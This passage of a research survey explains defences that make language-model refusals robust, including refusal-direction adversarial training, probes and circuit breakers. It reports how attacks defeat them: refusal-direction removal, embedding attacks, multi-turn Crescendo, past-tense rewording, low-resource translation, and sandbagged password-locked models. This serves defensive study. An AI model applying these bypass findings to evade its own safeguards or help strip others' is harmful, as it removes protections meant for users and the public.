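Training uses 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, 5,000 harmless conversations, and 150 harmless requests that look risky. Every four training steps, the procedure samples 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and records each one's hidden state at the last token of the user's turn. At every layer, it subtracts the average harmless state from the average harmful one to get a direction. It recomputes these directions during training because they change with the weights.

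Some of the harmful requests then pass through the model with the refusal direction removed at every layer. This is the removal step described earlier, written here with $r$ scaled to length one:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

The optimiser adjusts the weights to make the refusal more probable despite the disturbance. Harmless conversations are not disturbed, and nothing is removed after training.

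If $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a harmful request produces the state $h = (5, 5)$, then $h \cdot r = 3 + 4 = 7$, and removing the component along $r$ gives $(5, 5) - (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, -0.6)$. Suppose the model used to refuse whenever $h \cdot r$ was above 4. After removal, the dot product with $r$ is zero for every request, so no threshold on it can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The weights have to change until refusal also depends on something else.

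In this example, the model could use the direction $q = (0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $r$. The harmful request has a value of 1 along $q$, while a harmless request at $(-0.2, 1.4)$ has a value of $-1$. The model could therefore separate the two without using $r$, by refusing whenever the value along $q$ is positive. ReFAT depends on real models having some equivalent of $q$.

Removal also differs from a LAT disturbance in size. It moved this state by a distance of 7, while an adversary with a budget of 1 could move it by at most 1. ReFAT therefore has no $\epsilon$ to choose, although the developer still has to decide how often to remove the direction.

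### Do text attacks remove the refusal direction?

Yu and colleagues tested their premise on Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They applied GCG, PAIR, a genetic algorithm called AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreak templates to 400 harmful requests. For the attacks that succeeded, they averaged the change in hidden state from the original request to its modified version. This average shift pointed away from refusal far more than chance would explain, at all but the earliest layers.

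In Llama and Mistral, the average shift only partly matched the reversed refusal direction, with a cosine similarity that stayed below 0.6. The square of the cosine is the share of the shift's squared length that lies along that direction, so more than 64% lay in other directions. Much of that remainder could be a harmless side effect of a longer, stranger prompt, but the similarity alone can't rule out that some of it also makes the model comply.

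Yu and colleagues also tested causation by rerunning the successful attack prompts with the component along the refusal direction reset to its average value for the original harmful requests. Attack success fell sharply for all four attacks, and they saw no loss of text quality. This is stronger evidence, but adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even a question about yoga, so restoring it might block an attack that had worked in some other way.

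The claim about the worst disturbance is based on a comparison with 99 random vectors of the same length. Directions taken from the last few layers were among the most damaging. But random vectors are a weak baseline, as the refusal-margin example showed. A comparison with disturbances found by gradient descent, as in LAT, would have been more informative.

### What ReFAT achieved

The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3 8B, averaged over three automatic graders. The last column gives the number of forward and backward passes per update.

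| Training | GCG | PAIR | Removing the refusal direction | Passes (forward/backward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | – |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 1/1 |
| R2D2 (adversarial text) | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 2,566/6 |
| CAT (disturbed embeddings) | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 11/11 |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 11/11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 1.5/1 |

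ReFAT defended against text attacks about as well as LAT and CAT, using roughly a ninth as many passes. Its clearest advantage was against removal of the refusal direction, the attack it had trained on, and that advantage matters most for models with published weights. The comparison with LAT is also only approximate, because Yu and colleagues tested a LAT model released by Sheshadri and colleagues and didn't retrain it on their own data.

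On Mistral, ReFAT lowered PAIR's success rate from 69.7% to 21.8%. The models kept nearly all their general ability, and Llama answered 97.6% of harmless requests that look harmful, up from 97.2%.

Some GCG prompts still worked. In the examples that Yu and colleagues printed, the model left ordinary English, answering one prompt in Italian and another in slang. The refusal direction came from ordinary English instructions, so removing it may not imitate what happens inside the model in other kinds of language. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied requests.

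Other groups got weaker results with the method. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Mistral with ReFAT lowered PAIR's success rate only from 85.5% to 72.3%. The gap between this result and Yu's is large, though differences in test requests and grading may explain some of it.

### Keeping the direction fixed

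Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, suspected that recomputing the refusal direction during training was a mistake, and found that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. Their method, DeepRefusal, computes the direction once, before training. During training, it selects each layer with probability 0.5, and each token within a selected layer with probability 0.5, so each state loses its refusal component about a quarter of the time. They also start some training answers with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text and train the model to refuse from there.

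On Llama-3 8B, removing the refusal direction succeeded 92.5% of the time against the original model, 91.0% against LAT and 0.2% against DeepRefusal. Switching DeepRefusal from a fixed direction to recomputed ones, as in ReFAT, raised the figure to 75.8%. Even with the fixed direction, removal succeeded 36.9% of the time on Llama-2, and an attack that presents requests as code succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral.

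In the control experiments, GCG succeeded on 50% of requests after training with removal alone, 50% after training with harmful openings alone, and 2% after training with both. If GCG worked purely by suppressing the refusal direction, training with removal alone should have stopped most of it. But GCG also pushes the model to begin a compliant answer, and a model that can refuse without $r$ may still continue once it has started to comply.

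### Choosing coordinates or layers

ReFAT treats all coordinates of the refusal direction alike. The method of Yi and colleagues, LATPC, keeps only those that differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests. It pairs the requests, subtracts the harmless state from the harmful one in each pair, and calculates the mean and variance of the difference for each coordinate. It then selects the $k$ coordinates with the lowest variance and disturbs the state by

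$$h' = h - \lambda\, M \odot D$$

where $D$ is the mean difference, $M$ has a 1 for each selected coordinate and a 0 for the others, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

Suppose three pairs differ by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 in the first coordinate and by 9, 0 and $-3$ in the second. Both means are 2, but the second mean comes mostly from one pair. LATPC with $k = 1$ would subtract $(2\lambda, 0)$, leaving the second coordinate unchanged. A possible drawback is that selecting for low variance also favours coordinates that hardly change for any request.

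Robustness improved as $k$ grew until LATPC was using about 80% of the coordinates, which doesn't suggest that safety depends on only a small set of them.

On HarmBench requests, an attack that optimises a prompt template by random search succeeded 91.8% of the time against the original Llama-3 8B, 88.1% against ReFAT and 13.8% against LATPC. Most of LATPC's improvement came from a separate calibration step. While the model runs, LATPC uses a linear classifier to detect harmless requests that look harmful, and shifts their hidden states towards those of ordinary harmless requests. Without this step, the attack succeeded 67.9% of the time. Calibration is meant to reduce over-refusal, so it's odd that it blocked attacks, and on Mistral it raised the attack's success rate from 10.7% to 26.4%. On AdvBench, a second set of requests, the attack succeeded on Llama-3 63% of the time against LATPC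 with calibration and 65% against ReFAT. These results are so far only weak evidence for choosing which coordinates to disturb.

A developer can also narrow the search by layer. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) added a random vector to one layer's hidden state before each new token. On Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 96% of 100 harmful requests got a harmful answer for at least one choice of layer, and disturbing the most vulnerable single layer produced harmful answers to 41%. Using a vector computed from the gradient towards a harmful answer raised the single-layer figure to 82%.

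They describe these disturbances as small, but rescale each vector to the mean and standard deviation of the state it disturbs, which makes the vector exactly as long as the state. The result shows that refusal breaks under heavy noise, but gives little evidence of how stable refusal is under slight changes.

Their remedy, layer-wise adversarial patch training, adds the same kind of noise at layers where attacks had succeeded and trains the model to give its original safe answer. After 20 training steps, they blend the new weights with the old ones to protect general ability. The attack success rate at the most vulnerable layer fell from 36% to 13% on Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct, but only from 35% to 30% on Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. In Qwen, that layer was layer 14 before training and layer 19 afterwards. The conference version, *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* by Gu, Huang and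 colleagues (2026), reports as a main finding that robustness training can change which layer is most vulnerable. A developer who patches one layer therefore has to search for the most vulnerable layer again.

### What LAT does to the refusal direction

Training can also change which directions control refusal. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama-2 7B Chat, making it easier to remove. One might expect the opposite, because LAT disturbs hidden states in all directions and so could spread refusal over many of them.

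The researchers took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, subtracted the hidden states within each pair, and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. After LAT, the first two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance (54% and 20%), compared with about 54% in the original model and about 49% in a model trained with disturbed embeddings.

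They then computed a refusal direction from each model, removed it, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. More refusals mean a safer model.

| Model under attack | Direction from the original model | Direction from the LAT model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Trained with disturbed embeddings | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Trained with LAT | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The direction taken from the LAT model was the stronger attack on all three models. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to attacks using its own direction, because the other two models still refused some requests after their own directions were removed: 20.4% for the original model and 38.1% for the embedding-trained model.

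That comparison uses a different attack on each model. An attacker who can obtain the LAT direction can use it on any of the three, and the LAT model then refuses most often, though its margin over the embedding-trained model is within statistical error. This suggests that LAT slightly strengthened refusal but also made the refusal direction easier to find. Neither effect helps much when removing that direction defeats more than 80% of refusals. Xie found a similar result on Llama-3 with a different version of LAT, where removal succeeded 91.0% of the time.

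### How many directions carry refusal

ReFAT and DeepRefusal each train against one direction per layer or one for the whole model. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to look for other directions. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones while leaving its answers to harmless ones largely unchanged. They found directions that controlled refusal about as well as one computed as a difference of averages, or better, with fewer side effects.

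Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for several perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every combination $\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N$ with no negative $\lambda$ also controls refusal. These combinations form a cone, and the researchers found cones of up to five dimensions. A cone could still reflect a single mechanism that many directions disturb. Even perpendicular directions can interfere, because removing one at an early layer may change what later layers add along another. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also searched for directions where removing one does not affect the others, and found several.

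The choice of harmful requests matters as well. Joad and colleagues pooled prompts from their eleven categories of refusal and tested how many refusals in Llama-3 8B they could undo by removing each direction. Removing the direction for safety requests undid 14.1%, while removing one computed from a mixture of all eleven categories undid 69.5%. In Gemma 2 the figures were 1.8% and 81.1%. A direction computed from a narrow sample can miss most of what the model uses to refuse, which fits ReFAT's trouble with Italian and slang. But the success of the mixed direction also shows that the different kinds of refusal have a large part in common, which favours disturbing only the refusal directions if the developer samples widely enough.

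These directions also depend on how the model was trained. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse in three ways: imitating refusals, imitating refusals preceded by written reasoning, and learning to prefer good answers over bad ones. The three methods gave different refusal directions within the same model, though the directions from imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the separation between harmful and harmless requests peaked in the middle layers after imitation or preference training, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning. The wording of refusals also seems to matter, since Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, links repetitive openings to refusal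 concentrated in few dimensions. A direction computed for one version of a model may therefore fit the next version poorly.

### If refusal is not one-dimensional

If any direction in a five-dimensional cone can switch refusal off, training against one of them could still let an attacker use another. Xie and colleagues tested this on Llama-3 8B with directions built by Wollschläger's method. Attacks that removed a direction perpendicular to the usual one succeeded 90.6% of the time on the original model and never on DeepRefusal. For an independent direction, the success rate fell from 46.8% to zero.

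So training against one direction can protect against others, at least in one model. One explanation is that the model learns to use whatever evidence of harm remains. This is plausible because Zhao and colleagues, whose work *Minionese* reviews, found a separate harmfulness direction that can persist when a jailbreak suppresses refusal. Training with the refusal direction removed could connect this harmfulness direction to refusal by another route. Nobody has yet traced such a route in a ReFAT or DeepRefusal model.

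Another approach avoids choosing a direction to remove by guiding fine-tuning with a probe, a classifier that reads hidden states. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that removing refusal directions from models trained this way had little effect on how harmful their answers were. The attacks in those tests were not adapted to the probe, and earlier work has shown that attacks optimised against defences of this kind can get around them.

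The most direct response to a cone is to remove all of its dimensions during training:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{N} (h \cdot b_i)\, b_i$$

Five directions are still very few compared with 4,096, so this would keep most of ReFAT's saving in compute. But each removal also takes away evidence the model could use to recognise harm. In the two-dimensional example, removing both $r$ and $q$ sends every request to $(0, 0)$, so the model can only refuse everything or answer everything. Xie and colleagues saw a milder version of this with a single direction. When they raised the removal probability from 0.5 to 1, the model's protection against most attacks hardly changed, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 28.5% to 49.5%.

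## The case for redirecting harmful internal states

ReFAT and DeepRefusal train a model to keep refusing when its usual refusal signal is missing. But refusal mostly happens in the first few words of an answer, and a model that gets past those words can still write the rest. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, address this by changing the hidden states from which the model would write a harmful answer, so that the answer breaks down into nonsense.

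### Covering outputs instead of inputs

Nobody can list every prompt that leads a model to give instructions for a bomb, but the instructions are much alike whichever prompt produced them. Zou and colleagues argue that the internal states behind a harmful answer don't depend on the attack used. If so, a developer who changed those states would block every attack that leads to them, including unknown ones, and would only have to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs. Zou and colleagues call their method for changing the states circuit breaking. In their terms, adversarial training removes particular vulnerabilities and input filters reduce exposure, while circuit breaking removes the hazard itself, the model's ability to produce the output.

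They also argue from the length of an answer. An image classifier gives one output, so an attacker only has to succeed once, but a language model writes token by token, so the attacker has to keep succeeding until the answer is complete. Suppose an attack has a 99% chance of succeeding at each token. If the tokens were independent, the attack would complete a 200-token answer only $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, of the time. But tokens aren't independent, and an attack that changes how the model represents the whole conversation could succeed at all of them together.

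The argument has two weak points. First, developers can describe the set of harmful outputs but can train on only a finite number of examples, so the model must still generalize from them, as it must with prompts. This may be less of a problem for outputs, since answers to the same request vary less than the ways of phrasing it. Second, the argument holds only if the output at least roughly determines the internal state. Because attention brings in earlier text, the same harmful sentence could produce different states after different conversations.

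### Representation rerouting

The main version of circuit breaking, representation rerouting, uses two collections of text. The circuit breaker set contains examples that put the model into harmful states. Zou and colleagues used an uncensored language model to write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, then removed examples whose wording was too similar to the HarmBench requests they planned to test on. The retain set contains text on which the model's states should stay the same. It combines UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, with XSTest, a set of requests for testing exaggerated refusal.

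In a model with good safety training, a harmful request in the text may produce a refusing state instead of the state behind a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful answers without the requests that led to them, which imitates a model that has already got past refusal. For Llama-3 8B, they also added refusals to the retain set so that training would not damage the model's existing refusals.

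Training compares two copies of the model, the original with frozen weights and the copy that learns. Let $h$ be the original model's state on a harmful example and $h'$ the new model's state at the same token and layer. Let $u$ and $u'$ be the same pair for a retain example. The rerouting loss $L_s$ and the retain loss $L_r$ are

$$L_s = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right), \qquad L_r = \|u - u'\|$$

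The fraction is the cosine similarity between the old and new harmful states, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. $L_r$ is the distance a harmless state has moved. The full loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, \qquad c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength.

Take $h = (3, 4)$, and suppose training has so far moved the new state to $h' = (4, 3)$. The dot product is $12 + 12 = 24$ and both vectors have length 5, so $L_s = 24/25 = 0.96$. If training turns the state to $(4, -3)$, the dot product is $12 - 12 = 0$ and the loss is zero. At $(-3, -4)$ the cosine is $-1$, but ReLU makes the loss zero there too, so turning the state past a right angle doesn't lower the loss further. For the retain example, let $u = (1, 2)$ and $u' = (1.3, 2.4)$. The state has moved by $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$, so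 $L_r = 0.5$.

Zou and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$ and $T = 150$ for Llama-3, which gives $c_s = 10 - t/30$ and $c_r = t/30$. With $L_s = 0.96$ and $L_r = 0.5$, the full loss at three points in training would be as follows.

| Step $t$ | $c_s$ | $c_r$ | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.97 | 0.03 | 9.58 |
| 75 | 7.50 | 2.50 | 8.45 |
| 150 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 7.30 |

Early training focuses almost entirely on redirecting harmful states. The low retain weight $c_r$ does little harm then, because the two copies of the model start out identical and harmless states have hardly moved. Harmless states drift later because the same parameters process harmful and harmless text, and the rising $c_r$ pulls them back. The two loss weights become equal only at the last step.

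$L_s$ specifies where the new state must not point but doesn't give it a target. Llama-3's states have 4,096 coordinates, so the directions at right angles to $h$ span 4,095 dimensions, and any of them satisfies the loss. The loss also doesn't depend on length, so $(40, -30)$ is as good as $(4, -3)$. Zou and colleagues found that harmful states often became much longer once the breaker acted, although the loss doesn't reward this.

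They applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the frozen weights, in layers 0 to 20. Later layers keep their original weights but now receive states unlike those they learned to process, which probably explains the nonsensical output. One run took 20 minutes on a single GPU.

The cosine loss was preferred to several alternatives. RMU, an earlier unlearning method, pushes harmful states towards a fixed random vector. On Llama-3, this loss failed to converge. Pushing the states towards a new random vector with positive coordinates at each step worked, but the average attack success rate was 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral 7B, the RMU loss gave a lower success rate than the cosine loss, 2.8% against 7.0%, but reduced the model's abilities.

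### Results on attacks absent from training

The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench before and after rerouting. Zou and colleagues used an automatic grader and checked its judgements by hand.

| Attack | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, rerouted | Llama-3 8B, original | Llama-3 8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 77.4% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
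| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| TAP (transferred prompts) | 85.8% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translation into six languages | 34.1% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Altered input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steering of hidden states | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
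| Average | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate by 87% for Mistral and 90% for Llama-3, with little loss on standard tests of ability. Prefilling attacks give the clearest support for the argument, because they take the model past refusal and circuit breakers are designed to act on the internal states that follow. On Mistral, PAIR had the highest success rate after circuit breaking.

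The training text contained no attacks, so the protection carried over to attacks not used in training. However, training wasn't completely separate from attacks, because Zou and colleagues chose their training settings by testing on stored attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set.

The breaker acted at different points in two tests. When Llama-3 was given a prefilled harmful opening, its internal states turned away from their original direction from layer 10 onwards, before the model had written a word of its own. When Mistral was given a similar opening with the key word disguised, the change came only after the model had started writing. This supports the argument from length, since the disguise worked at first but failed a few words later.

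The method also worked outside plain chat. Zou and colleagues optimised images to make a model that reads pictures and text comply with 133 harmful requests. This is a demanding test because images can be adjusted in very small steps. The images succeeded 91.0% of the time against the original model and 14.3% after rerouting. They also asked Llama-3 to carry out 100 harmful actions through software tools and forced it to begin each answer with a tool call. Rerouting cut compliance from 82% to 14%.

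### How much depends on the examples

If protection came from covering the set of harmful outputs, it should depend on which outputs the circuit breaker set contains. Zou and colleagues split their data into six categories of harm, trained a separate Llama-3 on each, and tested every model on all six. Protection was strong within the training category. On the other categories, it depended largely on how similar they were to the training category, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities generalized better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to the choice of training category.

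This result limits the claim about unseen attacks. Rerouting can block a new attack that leads to a familiar kind of harmful answer, but an unfamiliar kind of harmful answer may get through without any special attack. A developer therefore needs to know the kinds of harm in advance, which is still much easier than knowing the prompts.

The form of the examples mattered too. On Llama-3, average attack success fell from 5.8% to 2.5% when the circuit breaker set included text that gets past refusal. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but also made the model less capable.

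### Reading the states without changing them

The same data can train a probe, which does not change the hidden states. Zou and colleagues tried a linear probe and a small neural network. The probe checked every token of the answer, and if it flagged one, the software stopped the answer and showed a refusal instead. They set the threshold so that false alarms were about as common as the rerouted model's refusals of ordinary requests.

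Averaged over five tests on Mistral, attack success fell from 80.6% to 19.0% with the linear probe, 14.3% with the network probe and 11.2% with rerouting. On Llama-3, it fell from 32.6% to 9.0%, 6.8% and 3.1% respectively. However, the network probe beat rerouting on Mistral against handwritten jailbreaks and altered embeddings.

Much of the protection therefore seems to come from harmful answers producing recognisable states, token after token. Changing those states adds less than one might expect. The comparison favours the probes, because the attackers didn't know about them and didn't try to fool them. A probe is also separate software, so anyone running the weights on their own computer can leave it out, while rerouting is part of the model.

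### Attacks on the embeddings

Zou and colleagues had reported that attacks that alter embeddings succeeded against the two rerouted models 15.7% and 9.6% of the time. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% against both models with attacks of this kind. Their attack also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers.

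When they presented the original results, Zou and colleagues had already described embedding attacks as unrealistically strong for language models. Schwinn and Geisler agree for proprietary models, whose users can only send text, and say the attack matters mainly for models with published weights. Both models in the test have published weights. The undefended models failed just as completely, so the result is little evidence on whether rerouting is better than other defences. It does count against the stronger claim that rerouting removes the ability to produce harmful output, because an attacker with enough access could still get that output.

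Grading can overstate the success of such attacks, because rerouted models often start a harmful answer and then lapse into nonsense. For *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) ran their own embedding attacks on the rerouted Llama-3 with 41 requests. The success rate was 90% with HarmBench's grader but only 29% with a second grader, StrongREJECT. They attribute the gap to HarmBench's grader, which they say tends to judge answers by their opening words. Schwinn and Geisler also used HarmBench's grader, but they read 20 of the answers from each model and found one false positive, so grading probably explains little of their 100% success rate.

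### Held back or erased

Rerouting could reduce its loss to zero without destroying any information. Suppose a model rotates every harmful state clockwise by 90 degrees, so that $(3, 4)$ becomes $(4, -3)$ and $(5, 0)$ becomes $(0, -5)$. Each new state is perpendicular to its old one, so $L_s$ is zero. But the distance between the two states is still $\sqrt{20}$, and rotating them back recovers the originals exactly. A trained model might not learn such a simple rotation, but the loss does not require it to erase the information in the states.

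A test on deliberately locked models supports the same conclusion. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) added rerouting to models that answer test questions correctly only when given a password. They found that the rerouting held back the ability without erasing it, since the ability was almost intact with the password and removing the rerouting adapter restored the ordinary lock. Even so, neither fine-tuning nor the fixed edits to hidden states that they tried recovered more than 19% of the hidden performance in the models they built. The ability was more likely to survive in this set-up than a harmful skill would be, because the rerouting applied to states without the password and the ability had to remain available with it.

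Other methods try to erase harmful information. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes representation noising, by Rosati and colleagues, which tries to remove usable information about harmful tasks from a model's intermediate states so that even someone with the weights would find it hard to restore. Its protection almost vanished when the lower layers were frozen during training, but freezing the upper layers made almost no difference, so erasure apparently has to start in the lower layers. Developers can also keep harmful material out of the pretraining data. *DETER* (2026) cites evidence that filtering out text related to biological threats can remain effective under extensive adversarial fine-tuning.

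If users can reach a model only through prompts, suppressing an ability may be enough, provided no prompt brings it out. Suppression is harder to maintain when the weights are published. A developer can merge the adapter into the weights so that nobody can simply detach it, but this achieves little if the original model can also be downloaded, as Llama-3 can.

### Harmful answers that look harmless inside

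The coverage problem returns when attacks use ordinary text. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) got harmful answers from a rerouted Llama-2 on only 10 of 520 requests. They suggested that in those cases the breaker had failed to detect harmful states unlike those in its training set.

Conversations provide much better evidence for this idea. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied Crescendo, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns. It succeeded in 54.2% of automated attempts against the rerouted Llama-3, compared with the 3.8% average that Zou and colleagues had reported for their attacks. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, so this doesn't contradict their results, but it raises the question of why the breaker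 stays inactive while the model writes a harmful answer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the rerouted model's states on the circuit breaker set from its states on the retain set. It correctly classified 99.9% of tokens in unseen examples. They then applied it to the harmful final answers of five successful conversations. When the model had the whole conversation as context, its states mostly resembled those for the harmless examples. When the same answer followed a direct harmful request, its states moved towards the harmful ones.

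The answer was identical in both cases, so the output did not determine the internal state. This is the second weakness in the argument for covering outputs. A circuit breaker set made of direct requests and their answers covers harmful text as it appears in that context, but the same text can appear in a different part of representation space after a different conversation. The sample is small, with five conversations and one family of models, but a few clear cases are enough to show that the output doesn't always determine the state.

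The model may still represent the harm elsewhere. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) studied three models under three multi-turn attacks. It examined internal states at the end of the user's message, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues examined them in the answer. Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as the turns went on, but the direction that separated them differed between attacks. The direction for one attack, X-Teaming, was close to perpendicular to those for the other two. The two studies' findings are compatible because a model can represent a conversation as harmful along directions that training on single requests did not affect. A breaker fitted to single requests would miss those directions.

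A developer could add multi-turn conversations to the circuit breaker training set, one attack type at a time, but that would make rerouting more like the adversarial training it was meant to replace. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tests published defences with attacks adapted to them, already groups circuit breakers with methods that train on known attacks and are intended to generalise to unknown ones. That description doesn't quite fit the original method, which trains on harmful text rather than jailbreaks, but it would fit a version extended in this way.

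### Later versions

Researchers have since tried to specify three things that the original loss does not: where to redirect harmful states, how to keep them separate from harmless ones, and which harmful states to include in training.

*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addresses where the harmful states end up. Its method, RepBend, rewards distance between the old and new harmful states. It also rewards similarity among the new states, which should lead to consistent refusals instead of assorted nonsense. Two further terms keep states and predictions on safe text close to those of the original model. Yousefpour and colleagues report reductions in attack success of up to 95%. However, the reward for distance has no upper limit, so the loss can keep falling as states move further away. Simko and colleagues point out that developers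 therefore have to choose carefully when to stop training.

Simko and colleagues avoid this with a triplet loss, which compares two distances. With $\bar{h}'$ for the average of the new harmful states in a batch and $d$ for distance, the term for a harmful example is

$$\text{ReLU}\big(d(h', \bar{h}') - d(h', h) + m\big)$$

If the new state is 1 from the average and 3 from its old position, and the margin $m$ is 5, the loss is $1 - 3 + 5 = 3$. Once the state is 6 from its old position and still 1 from the average, the loss is zero and stops moving the state. A matching term keeps each harmless state near its old position and away from $\bar{h}'$. Simko and colleagues prove that the circuit breaker and RepBend losses are simplified special cases of theirs. Neither directly separates harmful states from harmless ones.

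Such separation matters most for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *X-Boundary* (2025) found that models without an explicit boundary between the two groups treated the states of borderline requests as harmful, so it added one. On Llama-3, this method defended as well as circuit breakers against one multi-turn attack and refused far fewer harmless requests.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, September 2026) builds on the observation that attacks often transfer between related models that represent harmful prompts similarly. It trains a model so that the pattern of similarities among its internal states for harmful prompts differs from the pattern in another model, while also pulling those states towards a refusal direction. The defended model often gives fluent answers with no usable content, such as a description of an invented device. This avoids the garbled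 text that Wertheizer and colleagues found in many of the original circuit breakers' answers to harmless requests. Embedding attacks still succeeded 40 to 88% of the time on the two largest models they tested, which have 14 billion parameters.

The remaining gap is the choice of harmful states, and one way to address it draws on latent adversarial training. A safety-trained model refuses most plain harmful requests, so the states they produce may not be the ones that lead to harmful answers. Simko and colleagues insert a small adversarial network at a randomly chosen layer, train it to make harmful answers more likely, and redirect the resulting states. Under StrongREJECT, the embedding attacks described above succeeded 29% of the time against circuit breakers, 12% against the triplet loss alone and 5% against the triplet loss with the adversary. Under HarmBench's grader, the rates were 90%,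 66% and 76%, so the two graders give opposite results on whether adding the adversary helped.

Simko and colleagues also measured how well redirection carries over to altered text. They took 159 harmful requests with their answers and changed the capitalisation at random or translated them into five languages. They then divided the distance training had moved each altered text's state by the distance it had moved the original's, kept the lowest ratio for each request, and averaged these ratios. By cosine distance, circuit breakers scored 0.49, RepBend 0.64, and the triplet loss with the adversary 0.70. On average, then, circuit breakers moved the state for a request's least affected variant about half as far as the state for the request itself. The measure doesn't show how many variants would get a harmful answer, because moving a state half as far may still be enough to disrupt the answer.

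## The case for widening the training text

Simko and colleagues tested redirection with random capitals and translation, which are changes any user can make to a request. Hu and colleagues think the gaps that matter most are in ordinary language like this. If they are right, developers should first widen the range of training text, then disturb hidden states around that better set of examples.

### Failures in ordinary language

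Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests in the past tense, up to 20 times each. They counted a request as successful if any version got a harmful answer. With GPT-4 as the grader, the success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for past-tense ones. Against R2D2, the model trained on adversarial strings, it rose from 23% to 98%. A second grader gave lower past-tense figures (65% for GPT-4o and 56% for R2D2). Allowing 20 attempts favors the attacker, but a single attempt worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time.

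They also tried strings optimised to attack another model. As scored by the second grader, these strings worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 47% of the time, as often as rewording requests in the past tense. On the newer GPT-4o they worked only 1% of the time. OpenAI had apparently defended GPT-4o against this known attack but not against the much simpler past-tense one.

The future tense was less effective than the past tense, with 61% success on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about the future than about the past, or that models may treat questions about history as harmless. Only the first explanation describes a gap in the training text. If the second is right, the model has learned a rule that is often correct, and more examples would have to teach it the exceptions.

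A year earlier, Yong, Menghini and Bach found a similar gap in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) by translating 520 harmful requests into twelve languages. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but to 79% of them in at least one of four languages with little available text (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). The figure was 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of text and 11% for four with a lot.

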